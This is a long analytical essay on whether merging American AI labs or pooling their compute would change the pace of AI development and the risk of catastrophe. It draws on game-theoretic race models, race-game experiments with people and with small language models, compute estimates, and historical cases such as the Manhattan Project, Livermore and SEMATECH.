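Complete openness would slow capabilities research as much as a common rule would. If every lab immediately published its discoveries about capabilities, all labs would share the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would make every lab's AI more dangerous, so each would take the whole danger into account. A related effect appears in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, where separate companies do less research when more of it leaks. In practice, labs would publish late or withhold some discoveries, and foreign rivals could read what they published.

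Restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less. If one of the three slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would reduce their capabilities work only from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from binding all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because in their model, a firm's credible commitment to safety should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small enough, they speed up when one lab makes a small cut, because the race has become easier to win.

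### A race between people

Two experiments from 2026 test how players behave in a race, though neither can establish what real companies would do after a merger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 340 people recruited online completed a game in pairs, each playing a company developing a new technology. In every round they chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff.

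The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback rose with the fraction of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

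The researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance, failed. People in the 90% group played Unsafe about as often as people in the 60% group. A person's general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured before the race, also didn't predict how they played.

When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players copied their opponents. After an opponent had played Unsafe, a player's odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high. If companies behave similarly, one reckless lab could make the others reckless, and removing it could make the whole industry less reckless.

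The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out how each person had played in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect runs in the opposite direction. Patterns found after the main predictions have failed can also be due to chance. The result justifies another experiment, but it is weak evidence about AI companies.

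If falling behind does make developers reckless, a merger could reduce recklessness by leaving fewer developers behind. In a race with five developers, four are behind. Merging all five would leave no domestic developer behind, but the merged project would face the same pressure if it trailed another bloc. The experiment can't test this because every race had two players. A reckless winner who suffered a setback also lost only their own earnings, whereas in the theoretical models, fear of a shared catastrophe is one of the main reasons to hold back.

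### A race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models and added races with three, four and five players. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the authors, so the two experiments are not fully independent. The 180 larger races used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, and included 6,120 decisions. In each race, every company was a copy of the same model.

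| Players in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more or less reckless as the number of players increased. The choice of model mattered much more than the number of players. Pham and colleagues warn against attributing even the small changes to group size. Adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and lengthened the prompt, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

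The effect of falling behind also varied. Without any instruction about personality, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in about 20% of its decisions when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the researchers told it to be comfortable with high risk, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Being in the lead may not have caused this difference, because a player that often chooses Unsafe moves faster and so is more likely to lead. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

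It isn't clear that the models understood the game. When the researchers tested a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The OpenAI models may have done better, but the researchers did not give them the full test. These results are better evidence about how small language models play games than about how a company's managers behave when a competitor disappears.

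The experiments therefore do not resolve the theoretical disagreement. The table shows how each modeller treats a change in the number of developers, or in how closely they work together, and the result.

| Model | Assumption about the developers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Each team's capability comes from the same range, however many teams there are | Fewer teams usually mean less risk; a third team can help slightly if enmity is very low and teams know only their own capability |
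| d'Aspremont and Jacquemin | There are always two companies with unchanged research costs, working separately or jointly | Joint planning reduces research if less than half of it leaks and increases research if more than half does |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The industry's total resources are fixed, so fewer firms have more each | Fewer firms put a smaller share into speed and a larger share into safety |
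| Polborn | Each player can develop equally strong technology, however many players there are | Two players are the worst case, more are safer, and one takes no risk |
| Choi and colleagues | Firms either decide separately or maximise their joint profit | Separate firms may deploy too early or wait too long |
| Gan, main version | Each lab keeps its own compute, and extra labs don't add to the total hazard at a given pace | The hurdle falls from 10.6% a month with four labs to 8.3% with three and 5.0% with two |
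| Gan, other version | Each lab keeps its own compute and brings its own hazard | The hurdle is highest with three labs, but total risk still falls as labs disappear |

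## How much faster could a pooled project go?

Gan's model leaves out the chips that a real merger would give the new project. The best published estimate of their effect covers only how much sooner the project could train a model of a given size, not how much faster AI would improve.

### Epoch AI's estimate from July 2025

Berg and Ho estimated in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025) that putting America's AI chips under one organisation, with no other help, would bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year, and that a full national project would bring it forward by about two. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI.

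The one-year figure comes from Berg and Ho's estimate that a merger would give the largest American project four or five times as much compute as it had before. The compute in the largest training runs was growing by roughly that factor every year, so the merger would be worth about a year of growth.

For the full project, they assumed that the government would spend 0.8% of GDP a year, the Apollo programme's share at its peak. That is about $244 billion a year at 2025 prices. Three years of such spending would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. They checked this by projecting Nvidia's sales to American companies. On that trend, the United States would have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Their headline figure, 2 × 10^29, lies between the two and is about 500 times the size of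 the training run for xAI's Grok 3, the largest at the time.

Both methods involve similar amounts of money, so Berg and Ho's government would buy about as many chips as American companies were already on course to buy. The second year must come largely from using nearly all of them for a single 100-day training run, whereas a lab divides its chips between customers, experiments and several models.

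Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, more than New York City's average of 5.7 GW. Power stations larger than 3 GW have usually taken about five years to build. But companies already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. Berg and Ho concluded that chips would run short before power did. They did not account for how so much demand would affect chip prices. They also warned that a war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons to start such a project, could cut off the project's chip supply.

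### How the assumptions have held up

Companies have since spent far more than Berg and Ho assumed. Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is about 3% of American GDP, nearly four times Apollo's share, although the total includes buildings and projects in other countries. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

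Public money would therefore add less than seemed likely in 2025. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing that stops frontier compute from growing.

The forecast for chips now looks too low. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of them, or about 14 million. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the five companies' holdings grew at the same rate, they reached 27 million around September 2026, more than a year ahead of the forecast. Some of those chips are outside the United States, and some were probably still waiting for installation.

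The power estimate has proved the least accurate. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 GW for about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Berg and Ho's project would have only about 0.27 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Even if chips became 40% more efficient every year, as they assumed, 27 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 would need about 15 GW, and more if some of the chips were older. Berg and Ho expected the chips to run at 40% of their peak computing output, and they seem to have counted only 40% of the electricity too, but a chip running below its peak still draws most of its full power.

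Needing 15 GW would make the plan harder, but that much power is no longer extraordinary. OpenAI forecasts data centres totalling a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Those would be spread over many sites, whereas Berg and Ho tested the harder case of one giant training run in one place.

### The sum with figures for the end of 2025

Estimates that Epoch AI published in September 2026 allow a better calculation of what a merger alone would add. They cover the five largest American developers, which together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The last two columns compare that pool with what each lab had. Both columns are based on the assumption that a lab's compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in both 2024 and 2025.

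| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Pool compared with this lab | Months of growth gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 3.5 times | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.9 times | 12 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.1 times | 14 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6.2 times | 16 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10 times | 20 |

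Pooling would give the merged project 3.5 times OpenAI's compute. OpenAI would reach that amount by itself in about 11 months if its compute grew fourfold a year, so the new figures support Berg and Ho's estimate of about a year. The gain would be larger for a lab that starts with less compute, and the lab with the most chips does not necessarily have the best model.

Google and Meta don't say how they divide their chips between their AI labs and the rest of the business, so those two figures are the least certain. If DeepMind were at the top of its range and the other four at the bottom of theirs, the pool would be only 2.3 times the largest lab, a gain of seven months. If the four biggest labs all had about 1.64 million, which the ranges allow, the pool would be 4.4 times the largest lab, a gain of 13 months. Both combinations are unlikely.

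Pooling would save more time if compute grew more slowly. If OpenAI's compute only tripled each year, it would need 14 months to match the pool.

Pooling raises compute only once. The day after the merger, the project would have the compute OpenAI expected to have 11 months later, but from then on it could grow only as fast as its suppliers delivered. OpenAI has been growing faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share doubles to 40% after about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. If something like that happens, a later merger would have fewer chips left to gather.

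### Adding the cloud companies' chips

A government could go further and take the chips that American cloud companies own, including those that now run advertising systems or serve other businesses. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned the equivalent of 14 million H100s, about eight times OpenAI's compute. At fourfold growth per year, that gap equals 18 months of growth. The 14 million already include most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, so adding them to the labs' 6.1 million would count many chips twice.

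Eighteen months is probably too high, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI thinks that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million sold worldwide were running at the end of 2025. If 71% of those belonged to the five companies, the government would get five to six and a half times OpenAI's compute, which is worth 14 to 16 months. With threefold growth, the range would be 17 to 20 months. Including smaller American owners such as CoreWeave would raise the total, but it already counts chips in foreign data centres, which would be harder to seize.

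Few of those chips are idle. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta used about half of its own to choose the posts and advertisements its users see, according to outside estimates from mid-2025. A project that took all the chips would have to shut those services down, so the extra few months would cost the economy far more than merging the labs would.

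Adding up H100-equivalents also makes pooling look easier than it would be. The unit compares chips by the maximum number of 8-bit calculations each could do per second, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 H100s (Epoch AI, 2026). It leaves out the software written for each type of chip and the distance between data centres, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can still be unable to work together on one model. Anthropic's chips come from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, while xAI and OpenAI rely mainly on Nvidia's.

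### Why 3.5 times the compute would not mean 3.5 times the progress

Some research has to happen in order, because researchers need the results of one experiment to know what to try next. They also make smaller test runs before a very large training run, to catch problems that would be expensive at full size. Berg and Ho say this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a much larger model than its predecessors, took longer to train and needed more human work than expected.

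Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop, including four months of work that extra chips can't shorten. With 3.5 times the compute, the other eight months shrink to 2.3, so the model is ready after 6.3 months. That makes development 1.9 times as fast. Even unlimited chips couldn't make it more than three times as fast.

Researchers' time is limited as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

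(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes work by AI systems. If compute triples while labour stays the same, progress is about 1.6 times as fast (3^0.45). Gan assumes that progress rises with the square root of compute, which gives a similar figure of 1.7 times. Neither number is a measurement.

They also make the hypothetical bloc described at the beginning look less impressive. At 1.7 times the speed, its merger would neither save nor lose time, though it would still allow five more months of testing.

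Anthropic provides a rough check, because its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, slightly more than the jump that pooling would give OpenAI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (November 2026) reported that METR, an independent group, had found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's part below half, because Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute. Whoever is right, more chips and better AI assistants together roughly doubled the pace, so the chips alone probably less than doubled it. The comparison is loose, since spending also covers the chips that serve customers.

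### Customers' share of the chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving its roughly one billion users. That left only about 0.9 million of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for improving the next model. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

If a merged project kept serving all five labs' customers, and the other labs divide their chips as OpenAI does, it would have about 3.1 million H100-equivalents for research, again 3.5 times what OpenAI had. If it turned the customers away, all 6.1 million could go to research, which is seven times OpenAI's research compute, or about 17 months of growth. Turning customers away would therefore affect pace about as much as a second, smaller merger.

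It would also be very expensive. Anthropic's sales rose from an annual rate of $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $30 billion three months later, and this revenue pays for the next generation of chips. A company would be very unlikely to give it up, but a government project with a wartime budget might, particularly if its leaders didn't want the public or foreign customers to have the best models anyway.

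### Kaplan on algorithms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the strongest evidence that progress depends on more than chips. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits better algorithms with most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. That is less than a quarter of the estimate for Grok 3, released in early 2025, and about one two-thousandth of the training run that Berg and Ho imagined for 2027.

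The disclosure covers most but not all of the models. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Even so, the size of the largest possible training run now looks like a poor measure of pace, because companies that could have trained far bigger models often preferred to train smaller ones better.

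Pooling chips could still make a difference. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers find better algorithms by testing ideas on chips. A merged project would gain mainly by running more experiments, and Tadepalli's formula is a better guide to the speed-up than the ratio between two training runs.

Larger runs can also make better algorithms more valuable. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each piece of text, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient in one of 10^25. A pooled project could test ideas in larger runs than any single lab can run, and might find some that fail in small tests but work in large ones.

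Kaplan's figures pose a problem for plans to limit AI by limiting training runs, because most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than a tenth of the computing set as the threshold for approval under MacAskill's treaty.

### Shared findings against fewer independent ideas

A merger could speed up algorithmic progress directly by letting researchers see one another's work. Suppose three labs each run 100 experiments, and 40 of them are the same at all three. Between them the labs have run 220 different experiments, but each knows the results of only 100. After a merger everyone knows all 220, and in the next round they can run 300 without repeating any. The real gain would be smaller, since labs already learn from published papers, leaks and people they hire from one another. It would be smaller still if the project kept its teams apart for security, as Brundage has suggested.

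Repeated experiments also have some use, because a second team can catch the first one's mistakes. Labs that can't see one another's work are also more likely to try different things. If five labs each follow a separate approach with a 20% chance of a breakthrough, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. A merged project that pursued only the two approaches that looked most promising would need to raise the chance for each to 43% to do as well. Extra chips and people might achieve that, if the leaders picked the right two.

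The past year suggests that picking which developers should get the chips would be hard. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, yet its sales more than tripled in the following quarter, while demand for AI that writes code and works on its own grew especially fast. Meta's lab had nearly as much compute as Anthropic, but in May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. Someone dividing a national stock of chips in 2024 would have had little basis for predicting whether Anthropic or Meta would use them better.

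Bureaucracy could take away more of the gain. How fast a lab works depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire, which experiment to run next and when to give up on a failing one. When five companies compete, each makes these decisions differently, and the best-run company pulls ahead. A single project has one set of managers, who may be worse than the best of the five. Hadshar and Davidson, who expect pooled compute to speed up American AI, list bureaucracy and reduced innovation as reasons it might not.

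### A break-even calculation

The effect of pooling can be calculated from Gan's equation for how long the takeoff period lasts. The calculation below extends his model and doesn't appear in his paper.

He assumes that each lab's compute doubles every six months, which is the same fourfold yearly growth that OpenAI achieved. Since progress rises only with the square root of compute, a lab's capacity for research doubles every 12 months. If a lab puts *x*% of its compute into making AI more capable, the number of months it needs, *T*, is given by

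2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/*x*).

The 1.83 makes the answer 18 months when *x* is 50, as in Gan's main scenario. Now merge three equal labs. The project has three times the compute, so *x* becomes 3*x*:

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/3*x*).

If the project still puts 50% of its compute into capabilities, the right-hand side is 2.06 and *T* is about 12.5 months, so pooling saves five and a half months.

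| Share of compute spent on capabilities | Three separate labs | One merged project |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 12.5 months |
| 25% | 22.1 months | 15.8 months |
| 16.7% | 24.7 months | 18 months |
| 10% | 28.2 months | 21 months |
| 5% | 33.1 months | 25.4 months |

The merged project takes longer than the 18 months the three racing labs would take only if it cuts the share of compute it spends from 50% to below about 17%. One-sixth of the pooled compute is exactly as much as one lab used to spend with half of its own, so the break-even share is the same however strongly progress responds to compute. It does depend on how much compute the merger adds. For OpenAI, which would have 3.5 times its former compute, the break-even share would be about 14%.

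The 12.5-month estimate is more sensitive to its assumptions. With Tadepalli's exponent of 0.45 instead of Gan's square root, it becomes 12.8 months. If progress rose in full proportion to compute, as it might if AI systems did all the research, the estimate would be about 10.4 months. The calculation also assumes that the project gains no researchers. If the other labs' staff contributed enough for the merger to triple research capacity, the project would need only about eight months.

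Disruption would have to be severe to cancel the gain. At an unchanged 50% share, bureaucracy would have to reduce the project's research output by 42% before the project fell behind the separate labs. Alternatively, all capabilities research could stop for almost ten months while the companies argued about whose design to keep, and the project would still finish in month 18. This is because compute in the model keeps doubling every six months in the meantime. If the merger also held up deliveries of new chips, a much shorter delay would cancel the gain.

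Whether a pooled project would cut the share of compute it puts into capabilities that far depends on why the labs were racing. In Gan's model, a lab without rivals that had three times the chips would want the same 69-month schedule as under his common rule. It would put 0.02% of its compute into capabilities instead of 0.06%, so pooling wouldn't speed it up at all. A project whose leaders feared a foreign rival might put in 95% and finish in under ten months. The same chips could support either project, but supporters of a merger have the first in mind and critics the second.

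An outsider could tell them apart if the project published the share of its compute that it uses for capabilities. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that labs report how they divide their compute, how much of their research AI does, and how well people oversee that research. A merged project's charter could require the capabilities share to stay below 17%, a limit that inspectors could check more easily than a general promise to be careful. The limit would need regular revision because better algorithms let a project do more with the same share.

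### Chips that move without a merger

All these comparisons assume that without a merger each lab would have only its own chips, but labs already rent chips from their rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic also rented part of the neighbouring Colossus 2, and will pay up to $15 billion a year for both, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

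Colossus 1 alone had a quarter as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025, equivalent to about two months of growth at a rate of fourfold a year. It was about half of what SpaceXAI had been using. The managers of a merged lab might have made the same transfer, from a lab with spare chips to one that was short of them, but here one lab paid the other for the compute.

Google does the same on a larger scale. Its cloud business supplies Anthropic, one of Google DeepMind's main competitors, and has signed deals with OpenAI and Meta too. Anthropic has committed to spending $111 billion with it, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the company's draft share prospectus (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic plans to spend almost as much with Amazon.

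Rental weakens the claim that only a merger can give the best lab enough chips, and it makes the speed gained from pooling smaller than the ratio of 3.5 suggests. But a company will rarely rent out chips it needs for its own next model. Labs also keep competing under rental. SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 while planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what its lab was using at the start of the year.

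## What earlier mergers and joint projects did to rivalry and pace

The estimate that pooling would speed up AI assumes that former competitors would work well together. In the calculation for three merged labs, disruption would have to cut research output by 42% before the project fell behind the separate labs. Earlier mergers and joint projects give some idea of how likely a loss that large is. They also show whether rivalry inside the group fell and whether a project slowed down when it had reason to.

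### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, pooled the work of the United States and Britain. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), describes how Britain reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent scientists to every site because it couldn't afford a full programme of its own during the war. Inside the United States, the physicist Arthur Compton brought research on nuclear reactors together in Chicago. Enrico Fermi moved there from Columbia University in April 1942, and on December 2 his team produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

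Rivalry continued inside the project. A bomb needed either plutonium or a rare form of uranium, and in May 1942 four methods of producing them looked promising. The project's leaders couldn't tell which was best, so they recommended developing all four at once. Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago and the University of Virginia each worked on a different one. The scientists knew that meetings in November would decide which methods to keep, and Gosling reports "keen competition among the institutions" in the months before. Virginia's method lost. Brundage expects the same kind of contest between teams in a merged AI project.

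The German bomb programme shows why it can be worth keeping several teams. In January 1941 a German physicist's miscalculation ruled out graphite as a reactor material, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*. The Germans then depended on heavy water, which was expensive and hard to get, and they still had no working reactor when they surrendered in May 1945. Fermi's reactor used graphite, but the Germans couldn't learn of their mistake from American papers because the Americans had begun to keep their results secret. A merged AI project that gave all its chips to one team could make the same kind of mistake.

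The Manhattan Project was fast. President Roosevelt approved full-scale production plants on December 28, 1942, and the first test explosion came less than 31 months later. But the project started poorly under the army. In the summer of 1942, the officer in charge put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. General Leslie Groves took over in September, acted within two days to get the site, and won a higher priority for the project's materials.

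Pooling was only one reason the Manhattan Project moved quickly. Groves had the president's support and had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Secrecy let him ignore most peacetime politics. He also skipped pilot plants and fixed factory designs before the research was finished, which led to repeated shutdowns and repairs. Nobody can say how long separate American laboratories would have taken with the same money and priority.

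### Why the work continued after Germany fell behind

Groves did check one serious danger. In November 1942 he and the project's scientific committee discovered that Compton was building the experimental reactor under a stadium in the middle of Chicago without telling them. They worried the reaction might run out of control. Groves and a group of scientists spent several days satisfying themselves that the risk was small, then let the experiment go ahead. The day before the reactor first ran, he told the chemical company DuPont to start designing the plutonium works.

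The Manhattan Project had a much better reason to stop in late 1944. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late November, an American intelligence mission found strong evidence in Strasbourg that the German programme had not got beyond research and development. The last fears of a German bomb ended in April 1945, but the Americans kept working and tested their own bomb in July.

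Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the project from Britain, left when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave for moral reasons. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that the reason his colleagues most often gave for staying was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, in his view, were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

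Rotblat wrote this about 40 years later, to explain a decision that set him apart from his colleagues. But the CERN Courier also reports that few people at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, questioned whether to continue. It would have been hard for them to discuss the question. Security officers had compiled a file in which they accused Rotblat of being a spy. Their chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, so Rotblat had to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

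The war with Japan gave the government a reason to finish the bomb that was unrelated to Germany. Officials also saw the Soviet Union, then an ally, as a rival. Rotblat remembered Groves saying in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In May 1945 a government advisory committee concluded that the United States should try to keep its nuclear superiority in case international relations got worse.

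In June 1945, some scientists in Chicago objected through official channels. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area before using it on Japan, and called for international control of atomic power. The committee's scientific advisers, including Compton, Fermi and the head of Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer, disagreed, and the committee sided with its advisers. A national AI project might have similar channels for dissent and still continue after the threat that justified it had faded.

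### A second laboratory inside a state monopoly

The American government had a monopoly on designing the country's nuclear weapons after the war, and for several years Los Alamos did nearly all of that work. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a second laboratory to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb, and the air force supported him. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, resisted until early 1952.

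*Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) shows that the ambitions of the physicist Ernest Lawrence also mattered. His laboratory at Berkeley had lost most of its military work after the war. In 1950 he persuaded the Commission to pay for a giant particle accelerator at Livermore, an old naval air base in California. The accelerator was meant to make nuclear materials, but new uranium discoveries and cheaper reactors made it unnecessary, and the Commission cancelled it. By then Lawrence had a site and a group of young physicists with experience of a weapons test. Oppenheimer and the Commission's chairman had both opposed a second laboratory, but they found Lawrence's offer of the site and staff hard to refuse.

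Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 people and had well over 1,000 two years later, even though its first bomb designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, produced far smaller explosions than expected. The first failures delighted scientists at Los Alamos, according to *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Bartman, 2023), a history from Los Alamos. In the late 1980s, a Livermore scientist joked to an anthropologist, "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy."

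One of Livermore's current managers told Bartman that the government had founded the laboratory explicitly to provide competition. The early records that Hacker cites are less clear, and describe a laboratory that would mainly help Los Alamos with tests and contribute some new ideas. *Warhead politics*, an MIT thesis about the two laboratories, reports that Congress supported the competition and that an informal rule discouraged the laboratories from duplicating each other's work. Livermore therefore had to look for different designs.

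It is hard to tell how much this rivalry sped up American weapons research. Los Alamos tested the first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, too soon for Livermore to have made a difference. The strongest evidence that the second laboratory helped is a small warhead for submarine missiles. In 1956 Teller promised the navy a one-megaton weapon within five years. It would have to be less than a tenth the size of any existing one. In 1960 the navy deployed the first missiles with Livermore's new warhead. Los Alamos might have designed something similar if it had received the extra money and staff, but Livermore had made small, powerful weapons its speciality.

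Judging by Livermore, a government may not keep AI development in a single project for long. Los Alamos had a monopoly on US nuclear weapons design for less than ten years before dissatisfied scientists and an impatient military customer got a second lab. A national AI project would have both groups, and if its leaders rejected a team's design, that team could promise the armed forces something faster.

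Having two laboratories also let the experts at each criticise the other's work. In the 1970s Teller said the laboratories needed each other "to keep each other honest". Reviews became more frequent and thorough after the United States stopped test explosions in 1992, and each laboratory's scientists now examine the other's weapons every year. The two laboratories and a third, Sandia, split time equally on a supercomputer at Livermore. But the two design laboratories write separate software for simulating weapons so that they can compare the results. AI developers could pool compute in the same way and still check one another's work.

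The testing ban is an example of a common rule. It stopped both laboratories from conducting nuclear tests, which they had competed at for 40 years, without closing either one. The government could enforce the ban easily because it owned both laboratories and an underground nuclear explosion is hard to hide.

### SEMATECH and the cost of research

SEMATECH is the most closely studied case of American rivals pooling research without merging. Fourteen semiconductor companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded it in 1987 because they were losing ground to Japan. The Department of Defense paid about half of SEMATECH's budget of roughly $200 million a year. Each member contributed 1% of its semiconductor sales, up to $15 million. About 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were on loan from members for six months to two and a half years.

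SEMATECH's members worked together on manufacturing methods and equipment but still competed in designing and selling chips, and SEMATECH did not limit their own research. At first, equipment makers that developed a product with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to chipmakers outside the group for a year. The arrangement therefore reduced rivalry among members over manufacturing while giving them an advantage over other chipmakers. SEMATECH dropped the ban in 1991 after protests from outsiders and equipment makers.

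Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether SEMATECH led its members to spend more or less on research. Members might have spent more because they agreed to do more of the research that helps the whole industry, which each would otherwise leave to the others. Or they might have spent less because they stopped repeating one another's experiments.

Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 companies between 1970 and 1993, including six of the 14 members. They compared how members' research spending, as a share of sales, changed after joining with how it changed at companies that stayed out. They adjusted for each company's age, its research spending the year before, and industry-wide changes in each year. Membership appeared to reduce research spending as a share of sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points.

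In 1991, the SEMATECH members in Irwin and Klenow's sample sold $20.7 billion worth of products and spent $2.2 billion, or 10.6% of sales, on research. Irwin and Klenow estimated that SEMATECH had lowered this share by 1.4 percentage points, so without it the members would have spent 12%, or about $300 million more. That difference is about 9% of the whole sample's research spending. They concluded that members had saved money by sharing, but their productivity estimates were too imprecise to show whether members also made faster progress.

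Irwin and Klenow's study has serious weaknesses. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang (2003) obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped the results for two measures of research spending. One published reduction of 1.04 points should have been 0.01, although a version that gave more weight to large companies still showed a reduction of 1.53. Twelve of the 71 companies in the sample didn't make semiconductors. Only 11 made a broad range of chips. These included all six SEMATECH members in the sample, which left only five non-members that were closely comparable.

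Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the margins of error remained very large. They think SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but doubt that this reveals why the companies cooperated.

Sharing can also lead to more research, because it can make new projects profitable. Suppose two companies each need $90 million of groundwork and then $30 million of their own work to develop a product worth $100 million. Working separately, each would have to spend $120 million, so neither starts. If they split the groundwork, each spends $75 million and both go ahead. Total research spending rises from zero to $150 million. In AI, pooling chips could similarly lead to experiments that are too large for any one lab.

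Companies can spend less without slowing progress if they only cut duplicate work. In 1992 SEMATECH adopted a plan to shorten the time between generations of chip technology. American chipmakers recovered, but SEMATECH may have had little to do with it, because over the same years the dollar fell, a trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and the market moved from memory chips towards microprocessors.

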